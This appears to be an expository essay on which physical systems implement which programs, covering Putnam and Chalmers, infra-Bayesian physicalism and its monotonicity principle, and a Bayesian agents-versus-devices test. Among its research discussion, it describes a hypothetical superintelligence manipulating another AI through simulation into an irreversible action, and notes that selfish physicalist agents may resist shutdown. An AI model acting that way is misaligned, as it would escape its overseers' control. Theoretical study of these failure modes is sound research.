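Chalmers argues that the table records only what happened, whereas implementation also depends on what would have happened in other circumstances. A system that implements the automaton must go from any state labelled A to a state labelled B, however it reached the first state. Putnam's rock doesn't meet this requirement, because if one more photon had struck it at 12:00, by 12:01 it might have been in a state that is in none of the four sets and so has no label. The pairing holds only for the circumstances the rock was in during those four minutes.

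It also leaves out transitions that the run did not use. Suppose the automaton has two more states, C and D, which alternate with each other, and the run started in A. The table stays the same, so no state of the rock corresponds to C. A real implementation would have a physical state that counts as C and would lead to D if the system were ever in it. In Chalmers's terms, Putnam has matched only a trace of the automaton, meaning the states it goes through on one run.

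Bishop (2002) replies to Chalmers in *Counterfactuals cannot count* by defending a weaker claim, that every open system implements such a trace over a finite stretch of time. This matters to the question of whether a rock could be conscious. Tim Maudlin, whom Chalmers cites, found it implausible that disconnecting an idle part of a system could change what the system experiences, even though it changes what the system would do. An AI that needs the woman's policy doesn't need to settle this dispute. Her policy includes what she would do if the fare were £70, and a trace doesn't include that. The condition also separates her from the old recording in the camera's cable, which goes through the same images as she did but would show the same purchase at any fare.

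### A clock and a dial

Chalmers then shows that a small repair gets around this objection. The repair adds two parts to the rock. The first is what he calls a clock, a part that goes reliably through a fixed series of states whatever happens around it. A wristwatch tied to the rock would do. The second is a dial, a part that stays in whatever position somebody puts it in, such as a scratch on the rock.

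Write $[i,j]$ for the state in which the clock is at step $i$ and the dial is at position $j$. On the actual run the dial is at 1, and the labels for the four-state automaton are:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dial at 1 | A | B | A | B |
| Dial at 2 | C | D | C | D |

An extra photon no longer matters, because the watch keeps time regardless. C and D now correspond to physical states too. If the dial had been at 2, the system would have started in C and gone on to D. Every required "would have" statement is true except those about what follows the last step, and these are also true if the clock never stops. Chalmers concludes that any system with a clock and a dial implements every automaton without input. The counterfactual condition is therefore too weak on its own.

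He blames the use of automata without input, which can only follow a fixed sequence of states until they enter a loop. A clock can imitate any such sequence. Suppose instead that the automaton switches between A and B when it receives a 1 and stays put when it receives a 0. On a run where the inputs are all 1s, the labels in the top row still fit. But if the first input had been 0, the automaton would have stayed in A while the watch moved on to a state labelled B, so the pairing fails.

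A different addition, an input memory, rescues Putnam's argument. This is a part of the system that goes into a different state for every possible series of inputs, as a tape recorder does. Each input history then has its own physical state, which can be labelled with the state the automaton would have reached after that history. Chalmers shows that any system with an input memory and a dial implements every automaton that gives the same outputs as the system for the same inputs. He compares a machine that always outputs zero with one that tests whether its input is a prime number and then outputs zero in either case. With an input memory and a dial attached, the first machine implements the second.

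This ambiguity matters to an AI looking for its user only if the user is a text rather than a function. The remaining automata all respond to every input as the system does, so any of them gives the AI the woman's policy, which is all it needs unless she is a text and it must also know which program she runs. If she carried a video camera and a dial in her pocket, the AI could not tell whether she compares the fare with 60 or looks it up in a long table, because she would be implementing both programs. That would undermine any method that infers her goals from the internal workings of her program.

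### States with parts

Chalmers's remedy is to describe programs as combinatorial-state automata. The state of such an automaton is a list of components, $[S^1, \dots, S^n]$, and its rule determines each component's next value from the current values and the input. For example, the components could be the cells of a computer's memory. To implement the automaton, a system must have a distinct physical region for each component, and the regions must affect one another as the rule prescribes for every combination of their states.

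The four-minute rock illustrates the effect. An automaton might have two components, $x$ and $y$, each either 0 or 1. At every step the new $x$ is the old $y$, and the new $y$ is the opposite of the old $x$. Starting from (0,0), it goes to (0,1), then (1,1), then (1,0). Putnam's method can simply pair these four states with $r_1$ to $r_4$. But under Chalmers's condition, $x$ has to be the state of one part of the rock, say the left half, and $y$ the state of the right half. The left half then counts as 0 in the first two minutes and 1 in the last two, and the right half counts as 1 in the middle two.

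If the left half were in its first-minute state while the right half was in its third-minute state, they would count as 0 and 1, so the automaton's rule would require the left half to become 1. But if the left half just carried on as before, it would move to its second-minute state, which counts as 0. A watch in each half would not help, because the left half has to respond to the right half and a watch responds to nothing. A rock with a watch still meets the condition for implementing the automaton that merely alternates between A and B, since that automaton has only one component. Chalmers accepts this, because implementations of a trivial automaton ought to be easy to find.

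The definition also admits some false implementations of complex automata. In these, every region records the previous state of every region, so each combination of states leaves a unique mark that we can label however we like. The records grow at every step by a factor equal to the number of components. With three components, they are about $5 \times 10^{47}$ times larger after 100 steps, and the system would soon be larger than the known universe. Chalmers thinks a better definition would exclude even these imaginary systems, but he leaves finding one as an open problem.

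Sprevak argues that distinct regions are neither necessary nor sufficient. Signals at different radio frequencies can carry different components through the same space, and a PC with virtual memory moves its data around as it runs. To show that distinct regions are not sufficient, he divides an ordinary object into neighbouring regions, applies Putnam's construction to each, and treats whatever crosses their borders as the inputs and outputs between them. His argument against necessity is convincing, and Chalmers raises the virtual-memory case himself. His argument against sufficiency is less convincing. Sprevak says that it is not hard to make the transitions hold counterfactually as well, but he does not show how, and Chalmers's calculation suggests that the regions would have to grow explosively.

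### Causes, simplicity and purpose

Other philosophers restrict the labelling by requiring each physical state to cause the next. The Stanford Encyclopedia's example is a rock that warms up in the morning sun through temperatures $T$, $T+1$, $T+2$ and $T+3$, which one could label 0, 1, 0, 1. On this account the labels do not describe a computation, because the sun causes the rock to reach $T+1$, and the rock's being at $T$ does not. But every object has some causal structure, which can be described at many levels of detail. A model of a brain might divide it into large or small cells and use long or short time steps, and the brain would apparently be running all of these programs at once. Shagrir (2012), in *Computation, implementation, cognition*, likewise argues that theories on which not every object runs every program still let one system implement several automata simultaneously.

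On a simplicity account, whether a physical system runs a program depends on how complicated the labelling is. To label a rock with the states of a word processor, we first have to work out what the word processor does and then assign the results to the rock's history, one entry per moment, so the rock contributes nothing. Jack Copeland objected on similar grounds that Putnam's pairings are constructed after the fact. For an actual computer, a short rule about voltages covers every moment, including future ones. Tyler Millhouse formalises the simplicity account in *A Simplicity Criterion for Physical Computation* (2019). The criterion requires a labelling to preserve counterfactuals, then ranks rival labellings by simplicity, with an allowance for the complexity of the machine they describe.

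One objection is that genuine labellings can be complicated too. On a PC with virtual memory, the rule that connects a program's variables to voltages has to account for data moving between physical locations. In *Virtual Machines and Real Implementations* (2018), Millhouse replies that critics overstate this complexity. That seems plausible, since the operating system's tables are a fairly compact record of where everything is. But his criterion makes implementation a matter of degree, so an AI that used it would need either a threshold or a way to weigh users who are only partly implemented. The measurements also depend on the choice of reference machine, as they do with the simplicity prior.

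A third family of accounts appeals to function or purpose. On Gualtiero Piccinini's mechanistic account, a computer is a system whose parts have the function of processing signals according to a rule. Rocks are not computers because their parts have no function. The account also allows for mistakes. A calculator with a faulty transistor is failing to multiply, whereas on a purely causal account it is successfully computing something else. A user's slip of the finger would likewise count as a mistake. *Should Physical Computation be Understood Mechanistically* (2012) objects that the notion of a mechanism is neither fundamental nor general enough to explain what makes something a computer. Functions are also hard to identify for an AI that has only a physical description to work from. A chip arguably has its function because engineers gave it one, so the AI might have to find the engineers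 before it could tell that the chip computes.

Piccinini has since moved to what he and Neal Anderson call a robust mapping account. It requires, among other things, that a physical state give no more information about the rest of the computation than its label does. Putnam's rock fails this requirement because someone who knows that the rock is in $r_3$ knows that the run is nearly over, while someone who knows only that the automaton is in A does not. As *Mapping robustly mechanisms out* remarks, the new account is a surprising departure from the mechanistic framework Piccinini had defended.

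Some philosophers also doubt that physics alone could settle the matter. Searle concedes that a tighter definition could probably stop his wall from running every program, but his deeper objection is that nothing is a 0 or a 1 until an observer treats it that way. Sprevak proposes that the parts of a computer have to represent something. *Computational Implementation* (2016) treats physical realisation as a basic concept with no definition in other terms. These positions may be reasonable in the philosophy of mind, but they are of little use to an AI that has to find people in a world of particles. A basic concept gives the AI no procedure to follow. If computation depends on an observer, the AI has to identify an observer first, and an observer is already one of the agents it is trying to find.

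### What an agent detector needs from the rule

Under the simple mapping account, $\text{user}(h)$ would identify the woman's program in the woman, in her chair and in the air between them. It would also identify the program of every other possible user in each of them, including people who want the opposite of what she wants. Kosoy's requirement of a short causal loop between screen and camera could not rule out these other programs, because the chair is also in the room and would be running all of them.

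Fixing the physical inputs and outputs in advance removes most of these. Putnam accepts that we cannot label inputs and outputs as freely as internal states, and a chair does not read a screen or press keys. But somebody has to decide where the woman's inputs and outputs are, and choosing her muscles rather than her cortex can change which goals she appears to have. A detector for unintended agents, such as a goal-seeking subsystem in a neural network, would have even less guidance about where the inputs and outputs are.

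The rule can also be too strict. If every component of a program needs its own fixed region, the data-centre simulation of the woman doesn't run her program, because the operating system keeps moving its data, and an AI using that rule would conclude that nobody was there. The bridge transform in infra-Bayesian physicalism is a later attempt to work out from a hypothesis which programs the universe runs, without hand-picked regions. Attributing goals raises a similar problem, because a sufficiently contrived utility function fits any behaviour, just as a sufficiently contrived labelling fits any rock.

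Even with a good rule, one physical system will sometimes count as two agents. Chalmers takes his example from another of Searle's thought experiments, in which a person who knows no Chinese answers Chinese questions by following a program's instructions on paper. Chalmers counts two automata, one in the person's brain and one in the marks on the paper, and he suggests attributing a mind to a system paired with an automaton rather than to the system alone. If the woman at the terminal were following such instructions to bargain over the fare, her keystrokes would be the output of both programs, and the AI would still have to decide which of the two was its user.

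## How infra-Bayesian physicalism decides which programs a universe runs

Anyone can map a word processor's states onto the states of Putnam's rock, because the rock would have behaved the same way if the word processor had worked differently. In 2021, Kosoy and Alexander Appel published infra-Bayesian physicalism, a theory that uses the dependence that the rock lacks as its test. Roughly, a universe runs a program if something in its physical state depends on what the program outputs. The theory does not require anyone to choose which regions of space stand for which parts of the program. Kosoy has since renamed it formal computational realism.

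### Beliefs about outputs and about physics

Let $R$ be a finite set of programs and $\Sigma$ a finite set of possible outputs. A computational universe $y$ assigns an output to every program in $R$, and $\Gamma$ is the set of all such assignments. Most of these assignments contain mistakes. For example, one assigns 669,186 to a program that computes 678 × 987, and another assigns it 669,168. An AI that has not done the multiplication cannot tell which output is correct.

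A hypothesis also has a set $\Phi$ of possible physical states of the world. $\Phi$ can differ between hypotheses, since one might describe particles and another fields. The hypothesis, $\Theta$, is a joint belief about pairs $(y,x)$, where $y$ is a computational universe and $x$ is a physical state. It can include the belief that if the product is 669,186, then the calculator on Neptune displays 669,186.

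The belief involves Knightian uncertainty, meaning it is a set of probability distributions with no weights for how likely each one is. This way of representing beliefs comes from infra-Bayesianism, an earlier theory by the same two authors. In an interview with Filan (2022), *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, Kosoy says the theory's purpose is to analyse how agents learn when the true environment may lie outside their hypotheses. An agent that is part of the universe is always in this position, since it can't hold a complete description of something larger than itself. An infra-Bayesian agent judges each policy by its worst expected result across the set of distributions.

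Strictly, the members of the set are "contributions", which are like probability distributions except that their weights may add up to less than 1. The set must contain every mixture of its members and every contribution obtained by lowering a member's weights.

### The bridge transform

The bridge transform takes a hypothesis and adds a third item to each pair, the set $\alpha$ of computational universes that the physical facts don't rule out. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, Ogren's April 2025 revision of the theory, explains $\alpha$ with the product 7 × 9. If every member of $\alpha$ gives 63, the universe runs that computation. If one member gives 16 and another gives 42, nothing physical can depend on the answer, so nobody has entered 7 × 9 into a working calculator, worked it out in their head, or laid out 63 objects in a 7-by-9 grid.

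In intermediate cases, the members of $\alpha$ might agree on only the first digit of an output, or each might assign the same output to two programs, with that output differing between members.

The transform of $\Theta$, written $\mathrm{Br}(\Theta)$, is itself a set of contributions, now over triples $(y,\alpha,x)$. A contribution $\theta$ belongs to it if it meets two conditions:

1. $\theta$ gives weight only to triples in which $y \in \alpha$.
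2. For every function $s:\Gamma\to\Gamma$,
$$\mathrm{pr}_{\Gamma\times\Phi}\;\chi_{y\in\alpha}\;(s\times\mathrm{id})_*\,\theta\;\in\;\Theta$$

The first condition requires the true computational universe to be among those left open. The second is a substitution test, whose formula reads from right to left. The function $s$ replaces each computational universe $y$ with $s(y)$ and leaves $\alpha$ and $x$ unchanged. The factor $\chi$ then deletes every triple whose new computational universe lies outside $\alpha$, and $\mathrm{pr}$ drops $\alpha$ from the rest. The original hypothesis must already allow what remains. If the physical facts leave two computational universes open, swapping one for the other should not conflict with anything the hypothesis implies about physics.

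A contribution that puts all its weight on one triple $(y,\alpha,x)$ passes if $y$ is in $\alpha$ and the hypothesis allows every member of $\alpha$ to occur together with $x$. Kosoy and Appel add that this intuition did not lead them to the definition, and that they justify the definition mainly by its mathematical properties.

### A lamp and a one-bit program

The smallest example has one program, which outputs 0 or 1, and one lamp. Under the first hypothesis, the lamp works, so it is on if the output is 1 and off if the output is 0. Under the second, the lamp is broken and always off. Neither hypothesis specifies which output is correct.

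| Output | Outputs left open | Lamp | Working lamp | Dead lamp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | only 0 | off | passes | passes |
| 0 | 0 and 1 | off | fails | passes |
| 1 | only 1 | on | passes | fails |
| 1 | 0 and 1 | on | fails | fails |
| 1 | only 1 | off | fails | passes |
| 1 | 0 and 1 | off | fails | passes |

In the second row, the output is 0, the lamp is off, and the triple represents both outputs as compatible with the physical facts. The test substitutes 1 for 0, which gives an output of 1 with the lamp off. The triple fails under the working-lamp hypothesis, which doesn't allow that pair, but passes under the dead-lamp hypothesis, which does. Output 0 with the lamp on fails under both hypotheses.

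If the lamp works, every triple that passes leaves only one output open, so the universe runs the program. If the lamp is dead, some triples that pass leave both outputs open, so the hypothesis doesn't show that the program is running. But others that pass leave only one open. The 2021 transform can therefore establish that a program is running, but never that it isn't.

An unreliable lamp gives an answer in between. Suppose the lamp matches the output 90% of the time. Kosoy and Appel prove that, for a single program with two possible outputs, the highest probability of the program not running is

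$$1 - d_{TV}(\phi_0,\phi_1)$$

where $\phi_0$ and $\phi_1$ are the probabilities of the lamp's states for each output. The distance $d_{TV}$ is half the sum of the absolute differences between them. Here the lamp is on with probability 0.1 for output 0 and 0.9 for output 1, so the distance is 0.8 and the answer is 0.2. This is reasonable, because the lamp behaves exactly as if it followed the program 80% of the time and a coin toss the other 20%. It also shows why weights may add up to less than 1. Swapping the outputs deletes the 80% of cases in which the lamp follows the program, and only 0.2 of the weight remains.

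### Why a single probability distribution is not enough

An ordinary Bayesian would hold one distribution about the dead lamp, such as one in which the lamp is certainly off and each output has probability one half. The claim that the physical facts leave both outputs open then fails the test, because the function that replaces 0 with 1 moves all the probability to output 1, but the hypothesis gives output 1 only one half. In every full probability distribution that passes this test, the program counts as running, even though nothing in the universe depends on it.

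A Bayesian who knows the output has the same problem. If the output is certainly 0, the hypothesis rules out 1, so no triple that leaves 1 open can pass. In Kosoy's example, the universe would always count as running 2 + 2. She concludes that on Bayesian hypotheses more or less every program is always running, which is the result Putnam reached by a different argument. Knightian uncertainty prevents this because the set contains one distribution in which the output is certainly 0 and another in which it is certainly 1, and the substitution only leads from one to the other.

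If a hypothesis asserts a mathematical fact outright, the transform always counts that fact as physically manifest. Which programs it counts as running therefore depends on what the AI already knows, which is awkward for a theory that is supposed to describe the universe without favouring an observer. Kosoy and Appel raise this objection and tentatively reply that an AI which has learned the fact is part of the universe, so the fact now shows up in the universe's physical state, and any other agent who knows what the AI has learned should agree. They would like a theorem showing that physicalist agents reach agreement. An AI that serves the woman at the terminal would need such a theorem, because she and the AI should not disagree about who exists.

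### Copies, texts and values

A simulation of the woman in a data centre counts as running her program, no matter how often the operating system moves its data. This is because $x$ describes the whole universe, and something in that universe depends on her program's outputs. The transform records which facts about outputs are manifest, but not how many times, so a second exact copy of her doesn't change the result.

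Different texts can also count as one program. Suppose a hypothesis allows only computational universes in which the digit-by-digit multiplication and the rounding method give the same output. Then physical facts that determine one method's output also determine the other's. So if the AI knows that the two texts give the same output, the theory comes close to identifying an agent with the function it computes.

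Kosoy and Appel also define values on computations. They use a loss function, which is a utility function with the sign reversed. It depends only on the pair $(y,\alpha)$, not on $x$. This addresses what alignment researchers call an ontological crisis. If an AI cares about people and then adopts a physics of quantum fields in which nothing is labelled "person", a loss function over people would have nothing to apply to. In infra-Bayesian physicalism, every hypothesis yields a belief about pairs $(y,\alpha)$, whatever its physics, so the same loss function applies to all of them. An AI that wanted diamonds would care whether the universe runs a simulation of some physics in which "diamond" has a definition.

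*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* points out that this also makes it easy to define what it means for two agents to want the same thing. The woman has eyes and the AI has a camera, so a loss function over the AI's observations could not be hers, but loss functions over $(y,\alpha)$ have the same domain for both. The approach requires a strong philosophical commitment to the view that only computations matter, not what carries them out.

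### The case against Cartesian agents

AIXI's hypotheses have to predict an agent's inputs, and laws of physics alone don't do that. Each hypothesis also needs what Kosoy and Appel call a bridge rule, which locates the agent in the universe and translates the physical state into inputs such as the pixel values of its camera. They think this rule is likely to be longer than the laws themselves.

Kosoy and Appel argue that a few thousand extra bits can make learning far slower for practical algorithms, even though the number of mistakes a simplicity prior makes before learning a hypothesis grows only in proportion to the hypothesis's length. For example, the time an agent needs to guess a password grows exponentially with the number of digits. They also find the starting credences strange, since an agent with this prior considers itself about as likely to be a random clump of dust as a robot.

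Measuring simplicity at the agent's inputs also makes some implausible hypotheses look simple. "All the pixels are black" is a short description of a camera's output, so a hypothesis that the laws of physics change whenever this happens is only a few bits longer than the truth. The agent would take it seriously, even though throwing a towel over a camera should not affect physics. In physical terms the same hypothesis is extremely contrived, because it has to describe the camera and the towel as arrangements of particles.

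A Cartesian agent also can't use its own existence as evidence, because it takes that existence for granted. People consider the theory of evolution more plausible because it explains how they came about, and they then use the theory to predict that bacteria will become resistant to antibiotics. A physicalist hypothesis may contain zero, one, or several copies of the agent. Hypotheses with no copies don't affect the agent's choices, since no policy would make a difference if they were true.

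The most unusual argument concerns simulations. Suppose developers switch on a superintelligent Cartesian AI called Kappa. In a purely hypothetical universe, another superintelligence, Mu, wants to influence ours. Mu simulates Kappa's surroundings in a way that makes the bridge rule very short, so Kappa's prior makes it overwhelmingly confident that it is inside the simulation. Mu then chooses when to make the simulation depart from the real world, so that Kappa takes an irreversible action that suits Mu. This works only if Kappa can predict Mu's motives in some detail. Physicalist agents have no bridge rule to shorten, so the simulation hypothesis loses its main advantage over the true one. Kosoy and Appel claim only that a defence based on agreement among the leading hypotheses should be feasible, not that such attacks become impossible.

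A mathematician who studied infra-Bayesianism for three months under Kosoy's mentorship published a mostly critical review of it in 2023. The reviewer doubts that anyone will build an AI close enough to AIXI for this exact scenario to arise, and also questions whether physicalist hypotheses are short. These hypotheses don't need a bridge rule, but they have to specify beliefs about the outputs of programs and about how those outputs relate to physics. Kosoy answers that any agent needs beliefs about computations it has not yet carried out, so this requirement isn't specific to her theory. That seems right, but nobody has yet compared the lengths of physicalist hypotheses and hypotheses with bridge rules for a realistic case.

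### Choosing a policy without contradictions

The theory has its own answer to the problem of imagining a deterministic program with a different output. Let $G$ be the AI's own program and $h$ a history of its actions and observations. To evaluate a policy $\pi$, the AI considers only the set $C_\pi$ of pairs $(y,\alpha)$ in which $G$ outputs $\pi(h)$ on every history that it has really experienced. The loss of the policy is the worst expected loss that remains:

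$$\text{loss}(\pi) = \max_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[L(y,\alpha)\big]$$

The maximum runs over the contributions in the bridge transform, averaged over all the AI's hypotheses, that give weight only to pairs in $C_\pi$.

The AI's hypotheses already include computational universes for each output, along with the physics that goes with each. No contradiction arises, because the AI never has to add a false equation to arithmetic and derive the consequences. In the prisoner's dilemma against a copy, a good hypothesis would pair "$G$ outputs cooperate" with a physical state in which both computers cooperate. Dai left this kind of knowledge to an unspecified mathematical intuition subroutine, whereas Kosoy and Appel put it into the hypotheses, so it has to come from learning or from the prior, which they have not settled on.

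The restriction to experienced histories distinguishes the theory from updateless decision theory. A history counts as experienced if the universe runs $G$ on every earlier part of it. Without this restriction, the AI would have to account for copies of itself that someone had given false memories, so it could not trust its own memory and could not learn.

*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* describes these agents as using functional decision theory, but Kosoy gives a case where one might choose differently from an updateless agent. The agent first presses button A or button B and then faces Newcomb's problem. The predictor fills the closed box only if the agent would take that box alone whichever button it had pressed. An updateless agent takes only the closed box, but a physicalist agent that has pressed A may take both, because it regards the version of itself that pressed B as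 "not really me" and so can't predict what that version would do.

### Why running a program can never make things worse

The dead lamp allowed triples in which the program runs as well as triples in which it doesn't. Kosoy and Appel chose this deliberately, because a closer look at the lamp should only narrow down the possibilities. Somebody who examined it more closely might find small-scale features that depend on the program after all, so the coarse description has to allow that any program might be running somewhere.

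Suppose the AI plans for the worst case, and the one-bit program simulates an hour of somebody's pain before it produces its output. Let the loss be 5 if the universe runs the program and 0 if not. The loss is 5 with a working lamp. The worst case with a dead lamp is also 5, because the program may or may not be running. Oddly, the AI therefore sees no harm in repairing the lamp, and will do so for a small reward. If the program simulates an hour of pleasure instead, with a loss of 0 if it runs and 5 if not, the worst case with a dead lamp is that the program isn't running, so the AI has a reason to repair the lamp.

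The general result, called the monotonicity principle, is that running fewer computations can never be better. An AI can start with any loss function, but it will act as if it had the nearest one that obeys the principle. For a selfish agent, which cares only about its own experiences, death is the worst possible outcome and extra copies of itself are never bad. Kosoy and Appel note that this makes it harder to get such an agent to accept shutdown. For an agent with wider concerns, the worst outcome is the destruction of everything it cares about, and creating another disconnected world is never harmful.

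Human preferences aren't monotone in this way. Most people can imagine lives that are worse than no life, and the woman at the terminal would presumably want the machine in the example left broken. No monotone loss function can represent that wish, so an AI that looked for her goals among such functions would get this one wrong.

Kosoy and Appel suggested several responses to this problem in 2021. They thought the most plausible was that perfect physicalists would obey the principle, but humans evolved without needing to be perfect physicalists. The formalism might also be wrong somewhere. Or, since nobody can be certain that death is final, an apparent preference for death might really be a belief about what comes after it. If none of these works, one could accept the consequences.

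They also argued that the damage might be small in practice. An AI with the user's monotone loss function would go wrong when it had to choose between the end of everything and something worse, but by then a lot must already have gone wrong. It might also create several separate worlds, only some of them good, though it would usually have no incentive to. They mentioned an exception in which the AI builds a separate world for each of several users, and the world it builds for Alice contains atrocities against a copy of Bob, another user. That exception is not far-fetched, since it is ordinary to want an AI that serves more than one user.

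*Infra-Bayesianism naturally leads to the monotonicity principle* (2023) argues that the fault lies in infra-Bayesianism itself. The paper assumes that torturing more exact copies of a person in exactly the same way is worse, but less than proportionally to the number of copies. An infra-Bayesian agent expects the worst of everything it has not observed, so it acts as if the insides of quarks were full of tiny copies of every possible torture, and one more instance adds almost nothing to the badness. The agent also assumes that no ice creams exist beyond those it knows about, because ice creams are good. It would therefore create a person and torture him for a hundred years so that a child could have an ice cream.

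Kosoy replied that this follows only if the agent's uncertainty allows anything at all to be running somewhere. Her physicalist theory assumes this because the assumption gives hypotheses natural properties when an agent moves to a more detailed physics. She conjectures, but does not know, that agents need these properties to learn. On her account, the problem comes from the physicalist theory rather than from worst-case planning in general, and the case for monotonicity rests on her conjecture about learning.

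### The 2025 revision

Ogren's revision, whose mathematics he credits to Kosoy, removes the principle and starts by directly defining which beliefs about $(y,\alpha)$ are acceptable. A "computationalist hypothesis" is a set of contributions that gives weight only to pairs with $y\in\alpha$ and already contains the result of every substitution of the kind used in the bridge transform. Under such a hypothesis, one cannot be confident of a program's output unless the universe runs the program.

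The revision then replaces the original transform, which it calls liberal, with a conservative one. The conservative transform keeps only the contributions in the liberal transform that leave as much open as possible, those where no weight could move to a larger $\alpha$. It adds the results of all substitutions, then adds mixtures and versions with lowered weights to make the result a proper infra-Bayesian belief again.

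Nothing changes for the working lamp. For the dead lamp, the triples that leave only one output open drop out, because each has a counterpart that leaves both open, so the program now definitely isn't running. In the example with the simulated pain, the dead lamp has a loss of 0 and the working lamp a loss of 5, so a small reward no longer persuades the AI to repair the dead lamp.

The revision also matters for an AI that simulates its user to understand her. In this theory, a detailed simulation inside the AI's mind is as real as one anywhere else. Ogren argues that a physicalist agent will therefore avoid simulating suffering in detail and rely on rougher predictions. Under monotonicity, the agent would have had no such reason, because it could not have judged an outcome worse for including the simulation. He adds that too much of this caution might interfere with learning, and suggests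 that the agent might have to disregard what happens on a single trusted computer.

The conservative transform lacks the property that led Kosoy and Appel to accept monotonicity. When an AI rules out some of the possibilities in a hypothesis, the transform ought to rule out possibilities too and never add any. Ogren gives a counterexample, which also works for a world whose only physical state is the dead lamp. Before the AI knows the program's output, the conservative transform excludes every possibility in which the program is running. If the AI then learns that the output is 0, the hypothesis becomes narrower, but the transform now leaves only possibilities in which the program is running.

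In 2021 Kosoy and Appel mentioned a similar repair, which also kept only the maximal elements, as a "cheap way" to escape monotonicity, but they expected it to spoil the ability to learn. Ogren treats monotonicity as resolved and names the missing theory of learning as the largest remaining gap. But that theory is what would show whether the repair harms learning, so it seems too early to call the problem solved.

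### What has a proof and what does not

The proofs mostly concern the transform, and they assume finite sets of programs and physical states. Kosoy and Appel show that dropping $\alpha$ from the transform gives back the original hypothesis, so the transform adds information about computations without changing any belief about physics. Applying the transform again, with the manifest facts treated as the physical state, changes nothing. They also show that if a boundary separates an agent from its environment, and nothing else in the environment simulates the agent, the physicalist loss of each policy equals its ordinary Cartesian loss, so the theory agrees with the older picture where that picture applies. Ogren proves that the conservative transform always yields a computationalist hypothesis and can yield any such hypothesis.

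Nobody has proved that a physicalist agent learns. A proof would be a regret bound, which limits how much worse an agent does than it would have done if it had known the true hypothesis from the start. Regret bounds would also be the way to check Kosoy and Appel's rule for counterfactuals, which they call tentative because they have only one result in its favour. The reduced complexity of physicalist hypotheses should make learning faster, but this is also unproved. It is also unknown whether some list of reasonable requirements would be met by only one bridge transform. The transform has a liberal and a conservative version, each with a property that the other lacks, which suggests that the requirements may conflict.

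The 2023 reviewer's broader complaint about this record is that it contains many definitions and conjectures but very few theorems showing that infra-Bayesian agents have a desirable property that AIXI lacks. The reviewer advises newcomers to try the problems on their own before learning the formalism. The reviewer adds that two people had produced nearly all of the work in a few years, and that Kosoy herself would probably agree that strong evidence for the approach is still lacking. The reviewer also doubts that powerful AI systems will resemble any idealised agent closely enough for the theory to help, and suggests that a better theory of rational choice would not have helped Napoleon's schoolteacher to raise a peaceful citizen. This doubt counts against using the theory to predict how AI systems will behave, but counts less against using it to define an objective, where the theory describes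 what the AI ought to approximate.

In a discussion with Kosoy, another critic accepted that the theory gives consistent answers and called it a plausible guess, but did not think it cleared up the original confusion. He asked, among other things, whether he switches to a different algorithm when he drinks alcohol. Kosoy answered that she judges a philosophical claim by whether it supports an elegant mathematical theory that meets reasonable requirements, and that explaining people's intuitions involves too many messy details of human psychology.

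The question about alcohol matters in practice to an AI that has to find its user. The AI can use the bridge transform to determine whether the universe runs a given program. But if the user has had two glasses of wine, one program may describe her sober, another may describe her after drinking, and a longer one may take her blood alcohol as an input. The universe may well run all three, and the transform does not rank them.

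## A Bayesian test that sorts systems into agents and devices

An AI can use the bridge transform to work out that a universe runs the woman's program. The same universe also runs the programs in her watch and in the ticket machine, and the transform doesn't distinguish between them. To find its user, the AI also needs to know which systems pursue goals. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) proposes a test that compares two explanations of a system's behaviour, without considering what happens inside the system.

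Orseau and colleagues took the idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Under what he calls the physical stance, an observer predicts what a system will do from its physical make-up and the laws of physics. Under the intentional stance, the observer treats the system as a rational agent and predicts that it will act on its beliefs and desires. Both stances can apply to the same system, but one may be much more useful. Dennett also describes a design stance, in which the observer relies on what the system is designed to do, but they leave it out.

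Three of his examples show the difference. Newton's laws explain why a falling stone's path is a parabola, which a desire to reach the ground would not explain. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "start heating when the temperature is below the setting" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. The Go program AlphaGo contains a network that picks strong moves just by reacting to the board, without searching ahead. Even so, a mechanical description of the network would be a huge list of numbers, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is very short.

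### From stances to a probability

Orseau and colleagues call a system a device if the observer describes it directly, by a rule that maps inputs to outputs. They call it an agent if the observer describes it by the function it optimises and derives the outputs from that. Let $x$ be the inputs that the system has received and $y$ the outputs it has given. Each class assigns the outputs a probability, averaged over its members:

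$$M_d(y\,|\,x)=\sum_d w_d\,d(y\,|\,x),\qquad M_g(y\,|\,x)=\sum_u w_u\,\pi_u(y\,|\,x)$$

Here $d$ is a device with prior weight $w_d$, and $\pi_u$ is the policy of an agent with utility function $u$ and prior weight $w_u$. If the observer starts out thinking that agents and devices are equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{agent}\,|\,x,y)=\frac{M_g(y\,|\,x)}{M_d(y\,|\,x)+M_g(y\,|\,x)}$$

To find $\pi_u$, the observer works out which actions are best for $u$ at each step. Real agents make mistakes, so the agent takes one of the best actions with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and some other action with probability $\varepsilon$. The observer doesn't know $\varepsilon$ and averages over every value from 0 to 1. If the agent chose one of the best actions at $k$ of $T$ steps, the result is

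$$\pi_u(y\,|\,x)=\Big(\prod_{\text{best}}\frac{1}{b_t}\Big)\Big(\prod_{\text{other}}\frac{1}{A-b_t}\Big)\frac{1}{(T+1)\binom{T}{k}}$$

where $A$ is the number of possible actions and $b_t$ is the number of equally good best actions at step $t$. The first product covers the steps at which the agent chose well, and the second covers the rest.

In the experiments, a device reacts only to its context, which consists of its last move and whatever is in the square ahead. For each context $c$, the observer counts how often the system took each action, $T_{c,i}$, and how often the context came up, $T_c$. The probability for the whole class of devices is

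$$M_d(y\,|\,x)=\prod_c \frac{(A-1)!\,\prod_i T_{c,i}!}{(T_c+A-1)!}$$

This is high when the system does the same thing every time it is in the same context.

### A robot and two balloons

This example uses these formulas with invented numbers. A robot can move left, right, up or down on an open floor. A red balloon is three squares to the right and three up, and a green balloon is three squares to the left and three down. The robot's last move was to the right. It now moves right three times and up three times, and reaches the red balloon.

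Suppose an agent can want either the red balloon or the green one, with a weight of one half each. If the robot wants the red one, right and up were equally good for the first three moves, and up was the single best move for the last three. The probability of its path is then $(1/2)^3 \times 1/7 = 1/56$. If it wants the green one, all six moves were mistakes, with two possible mistakes at each step, so the probability is $(1/2)^6 \times 1/7 = 1/448$. The average of the two is 9/896.

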